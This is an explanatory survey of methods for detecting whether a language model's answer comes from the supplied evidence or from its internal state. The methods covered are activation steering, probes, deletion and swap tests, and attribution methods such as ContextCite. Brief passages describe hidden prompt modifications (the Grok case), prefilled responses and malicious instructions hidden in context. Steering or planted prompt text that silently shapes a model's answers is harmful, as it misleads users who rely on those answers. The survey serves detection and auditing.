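# Detecting when a language model's output is driven by its internal state and not by the evidence it was given

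## What it means for an output to come from evidence or from inside the model

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its output depends both on its input, such as a question, a document or a web search result, and on what training has left inside the model. People who use a model to read a contract or an X-ray count on the output depending on what they supplied. Sometimes it barely does, and they can't tell this from the text alone. Researchers have developed tests to distinguish outputs that depend on the input from those that mostly don't, some by changing the input and others by reading the numbers inside the model.

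Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that the AI company Anthropic opened to the public for 24 hours in May 2024, is an unusually clear example of output that comes from inside the model. Anthropic's researchers had found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when the model processed a mention or a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and they kept that pattern turned up. The model then brought up the bridge in response to requests that had nothing to do with bridges. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

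This case was easy to detect because Anthropic had announced what it did and the bridge was hard to miss. If a model instead leaned slightly towards one diagnosis or one supplier, and nobody had announced it, a user would see only a plausible answer.

### Inside the model

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, then the surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) write $p(R \mid C, Q)$ in *ContextCite* for the probability of a whole response $R$ to a query $Q$ with context $C$. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each computed from the context, the query and the response tokens before it.

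A language model's weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and then stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes afresh each time it processes a text. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Any information the model uses to predict the next token has to pass through the residual stream, so it is a natural place to measure or alter the model's computation.

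Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space of vectors. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the research behind Golden Gate Claude, call such directions features. To find them they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. It approximates each activation vector $x$ as a sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

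Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. A penalty during training keeps nearly all the $f_i$ at zero. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The sums accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features may leave up to 35% of it unexplained.

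Steering means changing the activations while the model runs. In the simplest version, described in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), the experimenter adds a constant amount of a feature's direction to the residual stream, so $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature, which means they held it at a fixed value, in this case ten times the highest they had recorded for it. Heavy steering damages a model. When Anthropic steered 29 features at strengths from −20 to 20, scores on a general-knowledge test held up between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. Even within it, turning up a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised a measure of age bias by 13%. A feature's name is therefore an imperfect guide to how steering it will affect the output.

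A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) uses probes to estimate whether the model took a fact from memory or from the passage in its prompt. The simplest of these probes computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the vector of activations. Training on labelled examples sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ maps $w \cdot h + b$ to a value between 0 and 1.

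### A counterfactual definition

Here, evidence means the parts of the input that bear on whether an answer is right. An output is grounded in the evidence if different evidence would have led to a different output. An output is internally driven if the model's weights or altered activations mainly determine it, so that it stays much the same when the evidence changes. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses a narrow version of this idea and counts a model as "visually reliant" if its prediction changes when researchers remove the image or make it uninformative. In the notation above, a response $R$ is grounded in $C$ to the extent that $p(R \mid C, Q)$ exceeds $p(R \mid C', Q)$, where $C'$ is evidence that supports a different answer.

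Whether an output comes from evidence or from inside the model is a matter of degree, because no output has only one source. A model needs its weights to read a contract. Even Golden Gate Claude used its prompt when a user asked for a love story. It wrote a love story, as requested, but the feature made it about the bridge. So it makes sense to ask how much the evidence contributed to a particular answer or part of an answer.

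When the evidence changes, a grounded model's output should also change in the direction the new evidence calls for. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested models that take images as well as text. They asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and then swapped in other patients' X-rays. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer and 13.6% when it called for the same one. The image had some effect on its answers, but what the image showed about the finding in question made little difference. Gemma-4-26B changed 53.6% of its correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer and about 22% when it called for the same one. Its answers did depend on the finding, but it still kept nearly half of the correct answers that should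 have reversed. If the evidence is missing, a grounded model should decline to answer. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat, Gemma replied 1,562 times that it could not answer because there was no chest.

The definition is hard to apply when the document and the model's training could each supply the answer. Suppose a document gives Paris as the capital of France, a fact the model also learned in training. If a tester deletes the document, the answer stays the same, although the model may well have taken it from the document the first time. The tester can instead change the document to give Lyon, but then the result also depends on which source determines the answer when the two conflict. Brink and colleagues raise this objection to earlier probing work, and build prompts in which only one source can supply the answer. These prompts provide clean examples for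 training a probe, but they don't settle how to classify the Paris case, where either source would have been enough.

### Four internal causes

**Recalled knowledge** is the most ordinary internal source of an output. It is usually called parametric knowledge, meaning what a model can recall from its weights without being told in the prompt. It becomes a problem when it conflicts with the evidence. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five models pictures of mammals with a fifth leg and asked how many legs the animal had. The models were right 2.5% of the time, after perfect scores on the study's unaltered pictures. Across seven kinds of altered image, 75.7% of answers matched the familiar fact. The models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for newer models, but the error shows the cause clearly, since "four" is correct for dogs in general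 but not for the dog in the picture.

**A learned bias** contains no such fact. In the X-ray audit, all 2,513 of LLaVA-Med-7B's answers were Yes, whatever the finding or patient. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* suggests that training can produce this kind of bias because "yes" almost always follows certain phrasings of the question in chest X-ray datasets, and a model can learn that pattern without locating anything in an image.

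**An injected feature** is a concept that an outside intervention, such as a steering vector, has made active without any prompting from the text. It can change an output without introducing an unrelated topic. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a function that multiplies two numbers, called it on 1 and 2, and asked for the output. With a feature for addition clamped to five times its maximum, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its arguments. In a similar experiment with a feature for errors in code, the steered model produced an error message for a function that worked. The prompt contained the code both times. In the addition example, the explanation fits the wrong answer, so a reader may not notice the error without checking the code.

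**A persistent fixation** is a theme or preference that recurs across unrelated prompts that give no reason for it. Golden Gate Claude had one because of an injected feature, but training can produce one too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the goblins that spread through several OpenAI models to a training reward. This last category overlaps with the others because it is defined by a pattern across many outputs, whatever the cause.

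### Inputs that look internal

In May 2025 a user asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to confirm a baseball player's salary. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Grok replied with a discussion of "white genocide" in South Africa. It is hard to distinguish this from Golden Gate Claude's behavior by looking at the output alone. But xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* also reports. If the company's account is right, the cause was text that the model processed along with the question but the user did not see. Removing that text should remove the theme. An investigator who can read the full prompt can check this quickly, but the user can't.

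Prefilled text is harder to spot because it sits where the model's own words would be. A developer writes the start of the response and the model continues from there, as Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains. This works because a model always treats the response so far as input for the next token. If a developer supplies "The answer is B, because" and the model fills in a reason, the model appears to have chosen B, although the developer did. Some providers have withdrawn the option. Claude Opus 4.6 returns an error for such requests, according to Laravel News' *Claude Opus 4.6 adds adaptive thinking, 128K output, compaction API, and more*. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can still prefill its responses.

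### Inputs that sway an answer without being evidence

An output can depend on the input without being grounded in the evidence, because a model can respond to the wrong part of the input. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested this with 60 medical questions from an Italian state examination. After the first answer, the experimenters argued for a different option and cited a made-up consensus for it. This overturned 94.4% of verdicts even though the real medical image was still in the prompt, and all 110 first-turn flips were to the option the experimenters had argued for. Expressing doubt without adding any content overturned 62.5%.

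The same applies to hints. The instructions given to a model in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) say that a follow-up question may add or remove evidence or may differ in its hints, and they list the two separately. Systems that store information about their users need a similar distinction. *Memadapter* (2026) lets this information shape how a reply is framed but tries to prevent its use as support for a factual claim. The distinction is not always obvious, since the opinions of real colleagues about a scan would be some evidence about the scan. Whoever designs a test has to decide beforehand which parts of the input should matter, and a bad decision makes the result unreliable.

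### Grounded and true

A model can answer correctly without grounding its answer in the evidence. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images, and didn't mention that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on one chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average without receiving any X-rays.

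They may have been grounded in something else, though. The wording and background details of a question can give the answer away, and a patient's history is itself proper evidence. "Grounded" is short for "grounded in this piece of evidence", so anyone testing for grounding has to specify which piece.

The opposite mismatch arises when the evidence is wrong. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models accepted fluent but false documents. A model that accepts a false document is using its evidence under the counterfactual definition, but its answer is still wrong.

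| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | A page in the prompt gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 km, and the model reports that figure | The page misprints the diameter as 4,375 km, and the model reports the misprint |
| Not grounded | In the tests by Asadi and colleagues, a model answers a question about an image correctly with no image attached | In the tests by Vo and colleagues, a model gives a five-legged dog four legs |

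Scoring by accuracy merges the rows of this table, so a right answer counts the same whether or not the evidence supports it. Deswal (2026), in *EviScope*, adds that a model can be right even when its evidence is insufficient or contradictory and it should not have answered. Scoring by support can instead penalize correct answers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) considers a correct answer that includes a true detail missing from a short reference text. A checker that requires support for every claim labels this answer a hallucination, but a fact-checker passes it.

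### The source that caused an answer and the source that supports it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of tracing an answer to a source. Corroborative attribution looks for a source that supports the answer. It depends only on the text of the answer and the source, so the same sources would support the same answer from a different model. Contributive attribution looks for the source that caused the answer, so it also depends on the model.

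Worledge and colleagues define contribution with a counterfactual about training data. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, and is then retrained without one document and asked again. If the new answer is "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed, because the new answer no longer implies the old one. If the new answer is "3,475,000 metres", the document did not contribute, because only the wording has changed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the idea to the prompt, without retraining. They delete parts of the context and score each part by how much the response's probability depends on it.

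Each kind of attribution can identify a sentence that the other misses. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, a search for support may find nothing, while contributive attribution should lead to that sentence. If a model answers from memory and the document happens to agree, a search for support will find the agreeing sentence. Citing it would be accurate, even though the model would have given the same answer without it.

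## Changing the evidence to see whether the answer changes

The simplest way to find out whether an answer depends on a document is to take the document away and ask again. This requires only the probability that the model assigns to a given text, not access to the model's activations. If a service doesn't return probabilities, a tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times.

### Removing the evidence

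The tester asks a question $Q$ with the evidence $E$ in the prompt and records the answer $A$. Then, keeping the wording of $A$ fixed, they compute how probable it is with the evidence and without it. The difference is the ablation score ("ablation" means removing a part to see what effect it had):

$$G = \log p(A \mid Q, E) - \log p(A \mid Q)$$

Suppose a model reads a contract and gives the notice period as 45 days. This answer has a probability of 0.90 with the contract in the prompt and 0.01 without it. The contract makes the answer 90 times as likely, so $G = \log(0.90/0.01) \approx 4.5$, using natural logarithms. Now suppose the model reads an encyclopedia page and gives 1937 as the year the Golden Gate Bridge opened. The probability is again 0.90 with the page, but 0.74 without it, so $G$ is only about 0.2.

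A score of 4.5 is good evidence that the model used something in the contract. The score of 0.2 is much harder to interpret because, as in the earlier Paris example, the model may not have used the page, or it may have used the date there even though it could have produced it without the page. A score can also be negative. If the page misprints the year as 1941 and the model still gives 1937 a probability of 0.50, then $G = \log(0.50/0.74) \approx -0.4$, and an answer of 1937 contradicts the evidence.

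This ambiguity makes deletion tests less reliable in practice. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well deletion shows whether a model took a claim from the supplied text or from memory. It used AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random claim of one kind above a random claim of the other, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Removing the whole context scored between 0.619 and 0.751 across six models, which is better than guessing but far too weak to establish where any single claim came from.

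### Swapping the evidence

The remedy is to replace the evidence with a version $E'$ that supports a different answer $A'$, and to see which answer the model now prefers:

$$D = \log p(A' \mid Q, E') - \log p(A \mid Q, E')$$

If the page now gives 1941 and the model assigns 0.85 to 1941 and 0.10 to 1937, $D$ is about 2.1 and the answer has changed to match the page. If it assigns 0.05 to 1941 and 0.80 to 1937, $D$ is about −2.8 and the answer has not changed. *Cited but Unused* gives a similar reason why deletion is a weak test, which is that removing a passage withdraws support from every candidate answer at once, so it never forces a choice between them.

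Removal and swapping are more informative together than apart.

| Without the evidence | With the swapped evidence | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| The answer becomes improbable | The answer follows the swap | The evidence supplied the answer |
| The answer stays probable | The answer follows the swap | The model knew the answer, but the evidence can override its memory |
| The answer stays probable | The answer stays the same | The answer is internally driven |
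| The answer becomes improbable | The answer stays the same | The text served as a reminder, and the swapped version still contains the reminder |

A swap shows whether the model's answer would have changed if the page had been different. It still doesn't show which source supplied "1937" when the page and the model's memory agreed, but that question is less practical.

The choice of which fact to change also matters. If a page is edited to say that a famous bridge opened in 1941, a model that still gives the real date may be right to disregard the page. A contract's notice period is a better fact to change, because 60 days is as plausible as 45 and the model has no independent knowledge of the contract.

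Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, ran a version of this test on 3,000 questions from two standard collections. They used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite the supporting passages with plausible errors. Three models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters, then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the altered one. The share of correct answers per question clustered near 100% with correct passages and near zero with altered ones. With the altered passages, models gave mostly wrong answers to many questions they had mostly answered correctly from memory. For example, Qwen2.5-7B named Joe Biden as president when it had no passage, but named "Oliver Trump" after reading an invented sentence about the 2024 election.

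So these models usually answered from the text rather than from what they had learned in training. The scoring weakens this result slightly, because the researchers checked only whether each response matched the true answer, and a response can fail that check without matching the planted answer. A stricter test would count only responses that changed to the planted answer.

### Altered pictures of familiar things

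When one detail of an image is changed so that the same question has a different correct answer, models that read images often fail to change their answer to match. The five-legged mammals described earlier come from such a test by Vo and colleagues, who also gave birds a third leg, added a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo and removed a piece from a chessboard. They kept the questions neutral ("How many legs does this animal have?") so that the wording could not suggest the familiar answer. Across all seven kinds of image, the five models they tested averaged 17.05% accuracy. When the models miscounted legs, 94.14% of their wrong answers gave the animal's normal number.

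Two further results make it unlikely that poor seeing or counting, rather than memory, is the main cause of the wrong leg counts. Vo and colleagues trained a classifier on the output of the image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small model. The encoder is the component that turns a picture into vectors for the language model. The classifier could tell four-legged from five-legged animals 95.26% of the time. The full model scored 49.71% on the same task, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Traces left by the image editing may have helped the classifier, but it's hard to explain the second result that way. Moondream-2B, a model with only 2 billion parameters that was trained to mark the position of each object it counts, got 74.36% of the leg questions right, compared with 4.76% for GPT-5.

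In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a cleaner design. They built 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears or a car's wheels, and kept most of the numbers small so that counting would be easy. They showed each picture to 25 people for a few seconds, and the majority answer was right for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, where Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, scored 64.6%.

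The rise from 17% to about 50% isn't evidence of progress, because the pictures and the format differ. *CounterCount*'s main test offers four options, so guessing alone would score 25%, although the models did nearly as well (46.8%) when they had to supply the number themselves. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) used another set of pictures and found that GPT-5's counting accuracy fell from 93.2% on the originals to 15.1% on the altered versions, with 84.5% of its answers following prior expectation. The effect also depends on the subject, since GPT-5 did better on the altered versions of that benchmark's industrial images (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

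Alzahrani and colleagues also looked for what triggers the familiar answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have been recognizing the subject in the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did warning the models that some images are digitally altered. Letting four of the models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 3.8 points. These gains are small compared with the 48-point gap between the models and people. The models gave the usual number more often when parts had been removed (64–67% of pictures) than when parts had been added (22–36%).

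These answers still depend partly on the image, since a model has to see a dog before it can recall that dogs have four legs. Errors of this type can also come from an expectation set by the rest of the picture, not from memory. Vo and colleagues also drew grids of dots and tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. They had invented the patterns for the test, so no model could have memorized them, yet 56.02% of the wrong counts matched what the surrounding cells implied.

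### Finding the passage that mattered

With a long prompt, a tester usually wants to know which part produced the answer. The obvious method, called leave-one-out, is to delete each passage in turn and compute $G$ for it. For $m$ passages this takes $m + 1$ runs of the model, as *Jevidence* (2026) notes, which is a lot of compute when each passage is one sentence of a long report.

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets by with fewer runs by deleting many sentences at once:

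1. Split the context into $d$ parts, usually sentences.
2. Make a number of altered contexts, often 32. In each one, keep or delete every sentence at random with equal probability. Write $v_{ji} = 1$ if altered context $j$ keeps sentence $i$, and 0 if it doesn't.
3. For each altered context, compute the probability $p_j$ of the original response, and convert it to $y_j = \log \frac{p_j}{1 - p_j}$. Probabilities are stuck between 0 and 1, while $y_j$ can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
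4. Find the weights $w_i$ and constant $b$ that best predict $y_j$ from the sentences present, by minimizing

$$\sum_j \Big(y_j - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

5. Read $w_i$ as the contribution of sentence $i$ to the response.

The term with $\lambda$ is a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. This fits the finding that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it is why so few runs are enough. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, and 32 altered contexts were enough to identify the two sentences that mattered. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of sentences the response depends on.

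Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how well the weights predict the effects of deleting sentences. They measured how far the response's log-probability drops when the top-scoring sentences are deleted, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions. By these measures, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, similarity of meaning and two methods based on the model's internals, on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. It also ranked a hidden malicious instruction as the most influential sentence in over 95% of attacks. This is useful for catching tampering with the prompt, but it also shows that a sentence can have a high weight without being proper evidence. The 32 runs take 32 times as much computation as producing the answer.

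### Cheaper successors

Most later work tries to reduce the computation this takes. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out by scoring groups of passages first and examining only the highest-scoring groups more closely, or by using a smaller model for the first screening. Both shortcuts lose some accuracy. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the results of earlier deletions to choose the next ones, instead of choosing them all at random in advance.

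Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid fresh deletions altogether for new answers. Their method, AT2, uses attention weights, the numbers that set how much each part of a transformer draws on each earlier token. Averaging these weights is an unreliable guide to influence. It worked fairly well on Llama-3-8B in the ContextCite experiments and badly on Phi-3-mini. But a transformer has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and some heads track the source of an answer much better than others. AT2 therefore learns one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$, and scores source $s_i$ as

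$$w_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention that the head pays to the source while the model writes the answer. Random deletions on a set of training examples supply the data for fitting the coefficients. After that, a new answer needs only attention weights that the model has computed anyway. AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many deletions for every answer. *Jevidence* takes a similar approach but trains on leave-one-out scores. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces sources through long conversations with AI agents, puts the saving at 64 runs against one. The drawback is that attention weights are internal to the model, so a customer of a closed service can't use these methods.

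In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm with a guarantee that the earlier shortcuts lack. It estimates every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ calls to the model. The number of calls does not depend on the prompt's length, so a prompt of a million tokens would need no more calls than one of ten thousand. Roughly, the algorithm turns tokens down partway in random combinations and uses derivatives of the output to work out what deleting each one would do. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do this with substantially fewer calls.

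The guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", meaning that the higher-order terms in its response to turning tokens down shrink quickly enough. Each call also takes more compute than an ordinary run and requires access to the model's internals. Liaw and colleagues found behavior consistent with stability in Llama-3.2-1B on a small retrieval task. It is still unknown whether stability holds for much larger models with very long prompts, where the savings would be greatest.

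### Accurate about deletion, poor at finding memory

All of these methods aim to predict the effect of deletion, and a method can do that well while failing to separate evidence from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, ContextCite scored an AUROC of 0.507 (confidence interval 0.413 to 0.605) on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 altered contexts per claim. This is indistinguishable from guessing and slightly below the 0.541 that leave-one-out scored on the same claims. Using more deletions didn't help, presumably because the ambiguity of a small $G$ carries over to each sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ContextCite can give a low score to a sentence that supports the answer if the model can supply the fact from memory.

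A poorly chosen threshold can hide a model's reliance on memory. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) turns leave-one-out scores into labels. It sets negative scores to zero, divides the rest by their sum, and labels a passage as used if its share is at least $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of passages. It treats any other passage as covered by the model's own knowledge. But the largest of $k$ shares that add up to 1 is always at least $1/k$. So if any passage has a positive score, however small, the rule labels at least one passage as used, even when the model answered almost entirely from memory. Shares can rank passages, but detecting reliance on memory also requires looking at the size of the total effect.

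### When the test misleads

Redundancy can hide a passage's influence. Suppose two pages both give the notice period, and the answer has a probability of 0.90 if either is present and 0.01 if neither is. Deleting one page leaves the probability at 0.90, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. ContextCite does better because a quarter of its altered contexts lack both pages. The full effect is 6.8 on its logarithmic scale, and a linear fit assigns each page about half of that, 3.4, before the penalty. But each additional copy halves the weight. With five copies, each gets about 0.4, and only one altered context in 32 is likely to lack all five. A practical solution is to group passages that state the same fact and delete them together. A swap also has to change every copy, or the prompt will contain contradictory passages.

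Deleting a passage can also change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. *Tokengeist* blocks the model's attention to a passage but leaves the text in place, so every other token keeps its original position. This doesn't solve the pronoun problem, because the model still can't read the sentence about Charlie. Liaw and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on how to partly suppress a token, and that some methods break the stability their guarantee requires.

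The image generators used to alter pictures share some of the biases under test, so people have to check every picture. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew four. It also helps to include a change that should not affect the answer, as the chest X-ray study did with X-rays that called for the same answer.

Sometimes many pieces of evidence influence an answer together, but deleting any one of them changes little. A summary of 200 customer reviews may be gloomy because of all of them, even though each has almost no effect on its own. ContextCite's penalty will then tend to set many of the weights to zero. Removing all the reviews would show their total effect but not how much each contributed. Scoring individual words can cause a similar problem. ContextCite's predictions became less accurate when Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this, and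 they suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once or that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

Influence can also pass through the model's own earlier words. If a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the age follows from the year, and the year came from the context. But a test of the second sentence keeps the first in place, so deleting the source may have little effect on the age. *Tokengeist* traces such chains backwards by finding what influenced a statement, then what influenced that, until it reaches an original source. This improved the results of ContextCite and attention-based methods across four models. A citation written by the model can't replace this tracing, because it can name a passage that had no effect.

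Finally, estimating probabilities by counting answers introduces sampling noise. In the bridge example, where the true probabilities are 0.90 with the page and 0.74 without it, a tester making 15 tries each way would expect about 13 or 14 answers of 1937 with the page and 11 without it. Chance could easily produce that difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need nearly 90 tries each way. In the contract example, where the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.01, the difference would be obvious from 15. Zhou and colleagues allowed for noise by calling a question mostly correct only above 60% and mostly wrong only below 40%, so that a small fluctuation could not move it from one group to the other.

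A model can answer consistently without relying on the evidence it was given. Vo and colleagues asked two models each question about their altered pictures five times. On average, 92.79% of the answers to a question matched the most common answer, but accuracy was 17.89%.

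## Reading the source of an answer from activations

If the model could have recalled an answer from memory, deleting the evidence reveals little about the answer's source, because the answer stays probable without the evidence. Activations may reveal more, since copying a name from a page and recalling it from memory could be different computations even when they produce the same word. If they are, a tester with access to the model's activations could use a probe to distinguish them after a single run.

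### Training on answers with only one source

To train such a probe, researchers need answers whose source they already know. An earlier probe by Tighidet and colleagues got its labels from conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory. The prompt states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and then asks where the tower is. If the model answers "Rome", the label is "prompt", and if it answers "Paris", the label is "memory". But the activations may also reflect the conflict itself, so the probe could learn to predict which source the model follows when they conflict. That doesn't help when the two sources agree.

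AttriWiki, the method that Brink and colleagues developed, avoids conflicts by building prompts in which only one source can supply the answer:

1. Take passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and have GPT-4o-mini pick up to three names from each. A passage on the Battle of Evesham, for example, mentions King Henry III.
2. Test whether the target model can produce the name without seeing it. The model completes a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, answers a direct question, and continues the passage from just before the name. One success out of three counts as knowing it.
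3. If the model knows the name, rewrite the passage without it, so that the model has to recall it. If not, leave the name in and remove a different one, so that both kinds of passage have lost a name.
4. Add an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, and let the model complete it.
5. Record the activations in every layer at the first generated token and at the last token of the name.
6. Train a classifier to predict from these activations whether the name came from the prompt or from memory.

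The labels are cleaner because step 3 sets them before the model answers. They could still be wrong if the model knows a name but fails all three tests for it in step 2. Counting a single success as knowledge makes this error less likely.

The main classifier learns a weight $\alpha_\ell$ for each layer, averages the layers' activation vectors $h_\ell$ with these weights, and applies the linear formula introduced earlier:

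$$\bar h = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad p = \sigma(w \cdot \bar h + b)$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer came from memory. Brink's team also tried a probe that uses only the last layer and one that replaces the linear formula with a small neural network.

They report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the "memory" and "prompt" labels, so the more common label doesn't dominate the result. Each F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and it is high only if both are high. For the "memory" label, precision is the share of answers with this label that came from memory, and recall is the share of answers from memory that received the label.

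On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the main probe scored 0.94–0.96 at the end of the name and 0.91–0.92 at the first generated token. The small neural network scored up to about 0.01 higher, with a top score of 0.96. A probe of the last layer alone scored 0.84–0.90. The learned weights were highest in the middle and upper-middle layers, so information about the source seems to be easiest to read before the model's final processing.

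### Other explanations for the high scores

A probe can score well by detecting something that is only correlated with the source of an answer. For example, well-known names may appear in passages with different vocabulary. To check this, Brink and colleagues trained two classifiers on the text of the passages alone. The classifiers scored 0.65–0.67, where guessing would score about 0.5. Words like "countries" and "nationalities" were more typical of the memory examples, and "towns" and "born in" of the prompt examples. These differences are far too weak to explain the probe's score of 0.96.

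This baseline doesn't rule out a simpler shortcut. By design, the name is in every passage labelled "prompt" and in none labelled "memory". A program that searched the passage for the model's answer would therefore get almost every label right without looking at the model's computation. The probe might similarly have learned to detect whether the word the model is generating has appeared before. The text-only classifiers couldn't use this shortcut because they saw the passage but not the answer.

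In another experiment, the researchers paired questions with unrelated paragraphs that happened to contain the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 72.4% and the neural network's to 54.1%, close to guessing. The network, which did best on the main test, therefore seems to have relied heavily on repetition, and the linear probe somewhat. But the labels in this experiment are less certain, because seeing the name in an unrelated paragraph may have helped the model recall it, and the researchers did not verify that the paragraphs were irrelevant.

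The probe's accuracy ranged from 92% to over 99% when transferred to two other question sets: SQuAD, where each question comes with a paragraph containing the answer, and WebQuestions, where there is no paragraph. These scores are less informative than they look, because all the SQuAD answers in this test count as "prompt" and all the WebQuestions answers as "memory", so checking for a paragraph would score 100%. The researchers ruled out that shortcut by adding irrelevant paragraphs to questions the model could answer from memory. The probe still labelled 92% of these answers "memory".

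The AttriWiki probe transferred less well to prompts that contradict what the model knows. It still scored 0.77–0.81 on them, compared with 0.64–0.76 for the probe by Tighidet and colleagues, even though only the older probe was trained on such prompts. Its score also varied by subject, falling to 0.63 on questions about companies with Qwen2.5-7B, where the older probe scored 0.76. Brink and colleagues attribute this low score to their training data, which had almost no facts about product ownership.

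When the model could answer either from memory or from the paragraph, as in the earlier example of Paris, the probe labelled 87.1% of its answers "prompt". This shows that the probe doesn't just detect whether the model knows a fact. It may also show that models usually read an answer from the prompt when they can, but the figure is hard to check because nobody has independent labels for these cases. The probe's accuracy is best established on the cases with reliable labels, but the probe is least needed there because deletion should also work well. If the model doesn't know a name, removing it from the paragraph makes the answer improbable.

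Its labels help predict mistakes. When a question required memory and the paragraph was irrelevant, relying on the paragraph raised the error rate by up to 70% (a rate of 20%, for example, would become 34%). When a question required the paragraph, relying on memory raised the error rate by about 30%. But many answers that came from the appropriate source were also wrong, because a model can misread a paragraph or misremember a fact.

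The probe takes little compute to run because it uses activations that the model computes anyway, whereas ContextCite needs 32 extra runs. But each model needs its own probe. Adding Qwen2.5-7B to the study cost $2.33 in GPT-4o-mini fees and took up to about ten hours on one graphics processor.

### ReDeEP's scores for context and memory

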